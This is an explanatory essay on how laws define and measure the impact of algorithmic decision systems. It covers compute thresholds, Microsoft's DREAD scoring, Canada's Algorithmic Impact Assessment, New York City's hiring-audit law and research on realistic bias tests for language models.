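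Some accounting software only records payments, while other packages help managers decide on layoffs, schedules and cuts to services. Richardson therefore wants officials to examine how an agency uses each package instead of exempting all accounting software. She also warns that blanket exemptions would encourage developers to design products that qualify for them.

The Commission reaches nearly the opposite results. Its guidelines give a spam filter as an example of an AI system, because it learns from labeled emails, and they exclude ordinary spreadsheets. Richardson's results make more sense for anyone worried about what governments do to people, but they are harder to reach. An agency can find out quickly whether its software learns from data, but under her approach it may have to wait for an official to study how its accountants work. Someone would also have to write an exemption for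 the clinic with the waiting list.

Definitions based on the decisions a system affects work less well for the most capable general-purpose models, which Lum and Chowdhury's essay did not discuss. When a company trains such a model, nobody knows all the decisions it will affect, and some feared harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, do not come from an official decision. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing contrasts the common harms of automated decision systems with the less certain but possibly catastrophic risks of these models. Recent laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a trigger. Training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and developers can estimate it before training starts as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words)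 in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes "systemic risk" but below the 10²⁶ in California's 2025 law on frontier models. The measure is crude because better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute, so legislators will have to keep revising the threshold.

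## Whether impact can be measured well enough

"Impact" is about as vague a word as "algorithm". A hiring tool affects who gets the job, how long applicants wait for an answer, and whether some of them apply at all. Someone has to decide which effects count and how to weigh them. Lum and Chowdhury draw an analogy to DREAD, a method Microsoft once used to rank security threats to its software. DREAD is an awkward model because Microsoft abandoned it, but the reasons it did so are useful to anyone who wants to score impact.

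### DREAD and STRIDE

The name stands for five factors:

- **Damage potential:** how much harm an attack would do.
- **Reproducibility:** how reliably the attack works.
- **Exploitability:** how little effort or skill it takes.
- **Affected users:** how many people it would hit.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find the flaw.

*DREAD Threat Modeling*, a University of Wisconsin text, teaches a version of DREAD in which a rater scores each of the five factors from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores. Other users average the scores, which ranks threats in the same order.

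Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modeling at Microsoft, complains in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that DREAD adds up numbers without defining their scales, so that a judgment can look like a calculation. *The DREAD Pirates*, a later post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that nobody could say what separated a 6 for damage from a 7, so raters disagreed, especially in the middle of the scale. Raters also tended to underestimate how easily outsiders would find the flaws in their own product. The disagreements mattered because teams used a cutoff to decide what to fix, for example everything above 6.5.

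Suppose a flaw scores 8 for damage, 8 for reproducibility, 7 for exploitability, 6 for affected users and 1 for discoverability. Its average is 6.0, so the team does not fix it. The next day somebody describes the flaw on a public mailing list. Discoverability rises to 10 and the average to 7.8, although the software has not changed. Microsoft needed a separate system for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two systems repeatedly ranked flaws differently. It therefore switched to a "bug bar", a written standard that assigns a severity to each kind of flaw.

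Lum and Chowdhury also bring in STRIDE, another Microsoft acronym. STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives its six categories as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer goes through a diagram of the software and asks which of the six could happen at each point. This produces a list of threats without scores, so a team could use STRIDE to find threats and DREAD to rank them, though people sometimes take STRIDE for DREAD's replacement. Microsoft was still using STRIDE in 2008, when Shostack was already criticizing DREAD.

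The bug bar also ranks flaws by what they let an attacker do. DREAD's failure is therefore a reason to define a scale's levels in words before anyone uses it, but it doesn't show that ranking by impact is hopeless.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has the best-known scoring system for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one with "the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests". The directive lists both rule-based systems and neural networks, so a points table like Stanford's would count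 if a federal department used it for such decisions.

A department with a covered system must fill in a questionnaire. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes as of May 2026, works like this:

1. Early in the design, the department answers 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 more questions about mitigation, such as whom it consulted and how people can challenge a decision. These are worth at most 77 points.
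3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of the maximum, the tool takes 15 percent off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.
5. The department repeats the exercise before launch, to check that the answers match what it built, and publishes the result.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists some of them from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since amended.

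| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

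This scoring shares some of DREAD's problems. A system with a raw score of 95 has 56 percent of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. To get a deduction, the department needs 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points, it gets no deduction. With 62, the system's score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent, which puts it in Level II. Under the 2023 duties, that one point would determine whether a human had to make the final decision.

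The weights are odd too. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for questions about impact, and the question about the type of decision can add up to 8. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact, and no other points, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which is rated "moderate impact". A real system would get points elsewhere, but the example shows how much of the "impact level" comes from other features of a project.

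Worse, the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer. A department that never investigated a risk can therefore score the same as one that investigated and found nothing. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would also give departments a reason to find out.

Still, the tool assesses systems on more than their technique. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include one for a system that helps staff prioritize employment insurance claims. It scored 30, with 29 mitigation points, and was rated Level I, which required neither peer review nor public notice. Many people would call that system AI, yet it faced lighter requirements than a crude formula for refusing benefits probably would.

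There is little evidence on how well departments fill in the form. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a wiki page for officials, lists a guide intended to "improve the consistency and quality" of their answers, which suggests that the answers needed improvement. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team behind the assessment calls it a work in progress and has changed its scoring over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. No one appears to have published the obvious study, in which two teams would assess the same system separately and compare their levels.

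### New York City's hiring law

New York City chose a narrower measure of impact. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 60 of the men and 27 of the women:

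- Men's selection rate: 60 / 200 = 0.30
- Women's selection rate: 27 / 150 = 0.18
- Women's impact ratio: 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60

The calculation is the same whether decisions come from a neural network, a points table or a manager, because the auditor needs only to know how many people applied and how many got through. This is what Lum and Chowdhury were asking for, at least for evaluation.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. In this example, the tool would have to select nine more women to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though it may have to defend itself under ordinary discrimination law.

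For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, equal shares of men and women may score above the median while very different shares get an interview.

The law's narrow scope was a bigger problem. It covers only tools derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and the city's rules add that a computer must have helped choose the inputs and their weights. This excludes hand-written points tables. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the rules define as the employer relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.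 An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply.

Many employers may have decided that their tools fall outside the law's definition. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool isn't covered.

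A report published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that some of the missing audits were violations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it had received two in two years. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, three quarters of the calls never reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

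The impact ratio was the part of the law that worked. With broader coverage, an employer could no longer have escaped the law by saying that a human also looked at the application. But however well the law defines impact, rejected applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it was used.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessors partly construct the impacts they measure. They use "impact" to mean what an institution has agreed to record about a harm, which can differ greatly from what happened to the person harmed. For example, audits under Local Law 144 record differences by sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool that rejects nearly every applicant over 60 can have an audit that shows no problems.

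This is also true of nearly every measure that governments use. Unemployment figures depend on a decision about who counts as looking for work, and they are still worth having. Metcalf and colleagues don't want to abandon assessments either. They want the recorded impacts to be as close as possible to the harms, and they want affected people to help choose which impacts to record. Stanford's residents, for example, could easily have told the hospital that its formula ignored contact with infected patients.

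Gaming is harder to deal with. An organization that assesses itself has an interest in a low score, and Canada's form gives it several ways to get one. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, which compares impact assessments in fields such as privacy and the environment, warns against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". The best reply is that somebody else can check the answers. Canada publishes the completed forms, and departments must be ready to supply supporting documents. In New York, a first review of 32 companies found one violation, and a second review of the same companies found 17 possible ones. Such checks need funding, but they don't need a better theory of impact.

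The most fundamental criticism comes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. His main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product can predict job performance. When journalists tested one video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score.

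A tool that ignored the applications and selected a fifth of the candidates at random would give men and women the same chance. With enough applicants, its impact ratio would be close to 1, a nearly perfect result. It would still be useless and would waste the time of everyone who recorded a video for it. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centers. An audit that compares applicants for the same job cannot detect this inequality between jobs.

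He makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will commit another crime. ProPublica, a news organization, found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even if the rates had been equal, people could still have objected to jailing anyone for a predicted crime, or to giving defendants no good way to challenge the score.

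This seems right about group statistics, but it is not an argument against measuring impact. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics, as long as nobody treats a good number as the goal. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.60 has good reason to investigate, but can conclude very little from a ratio of 1. His objections also concern effects on people, such as humiliation and lost appeals, that the usual statistics leave out.

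Researchers can measure some of those effects directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, proposes judging a prediction tool as a change in policy, by comparing what happens with it and without it. The paper cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another trial, officials gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended programs for unemployed people, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it, which a test of the tool's predictions alone could not have revealed.

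Such comparisons also help settle what "impact" means, because an effect is always relative to an alternative. Stanford's formula did badly compared with the lists that department heads later drew up, but it might have looked fine compared with a policy of vaccinating the most senior staff first. The alternative isn't always easy to isolate. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state adopted a risk assessment tool, but they warn that such successes are hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms. Trials also take years, so a law still needs a proxy for impact, such as the type of decision, to define which systems it covers.

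### Tests in realistic use

Lum later took up the problem of proxies in *Bias in Language Models* (2024), written with Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues. They asked whether the standard tests of bias in language models predict how the models behave when people give them ordinary work. In these quick tests, a researcher gives the model a short sentence about, say, a plumber and checks whether it favors "he" or "she" as the next word. Lum and her co-authors call these "trick tests" because hardly anyone uses a language model that way. They call the alternative RUTEd evaluation, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

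They chose one well-studied kind of bias, the association of occupations with gender, and measured it in three ways:

- **Neutrality:** how evenly the model uses male and female words.
- **Skew:** whether it leans toward one gender overall.
- **Stereotype:** whether its choices follow the usual stereotypes about each occupation.

They calculated all three from the standard tests, then calculated matching versions from longer texts. To get those texts, they had seven language models repeatedly write children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English.

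The two sets of results had no meaningful relationship. A developer who used the standard tests to pick the least biased of the seven models would have found the one that was least biased on the realistic tasks about one time in seven, which is no better than chance. The standard tests are short and cost almost nothing to run, but here they were not a good substitute for realistic ones.

The study is small, covering seven models and one kind of bias, and the models are now old. It is still good evidence for the essay's premise that effects depend on the setting, and it should worry anyone who writes an easy-to-run standard test into law. The realistic tests also did not measure tangible effects. The researchers counted gendered words in bedtime stories but did not study any children who might hear them.
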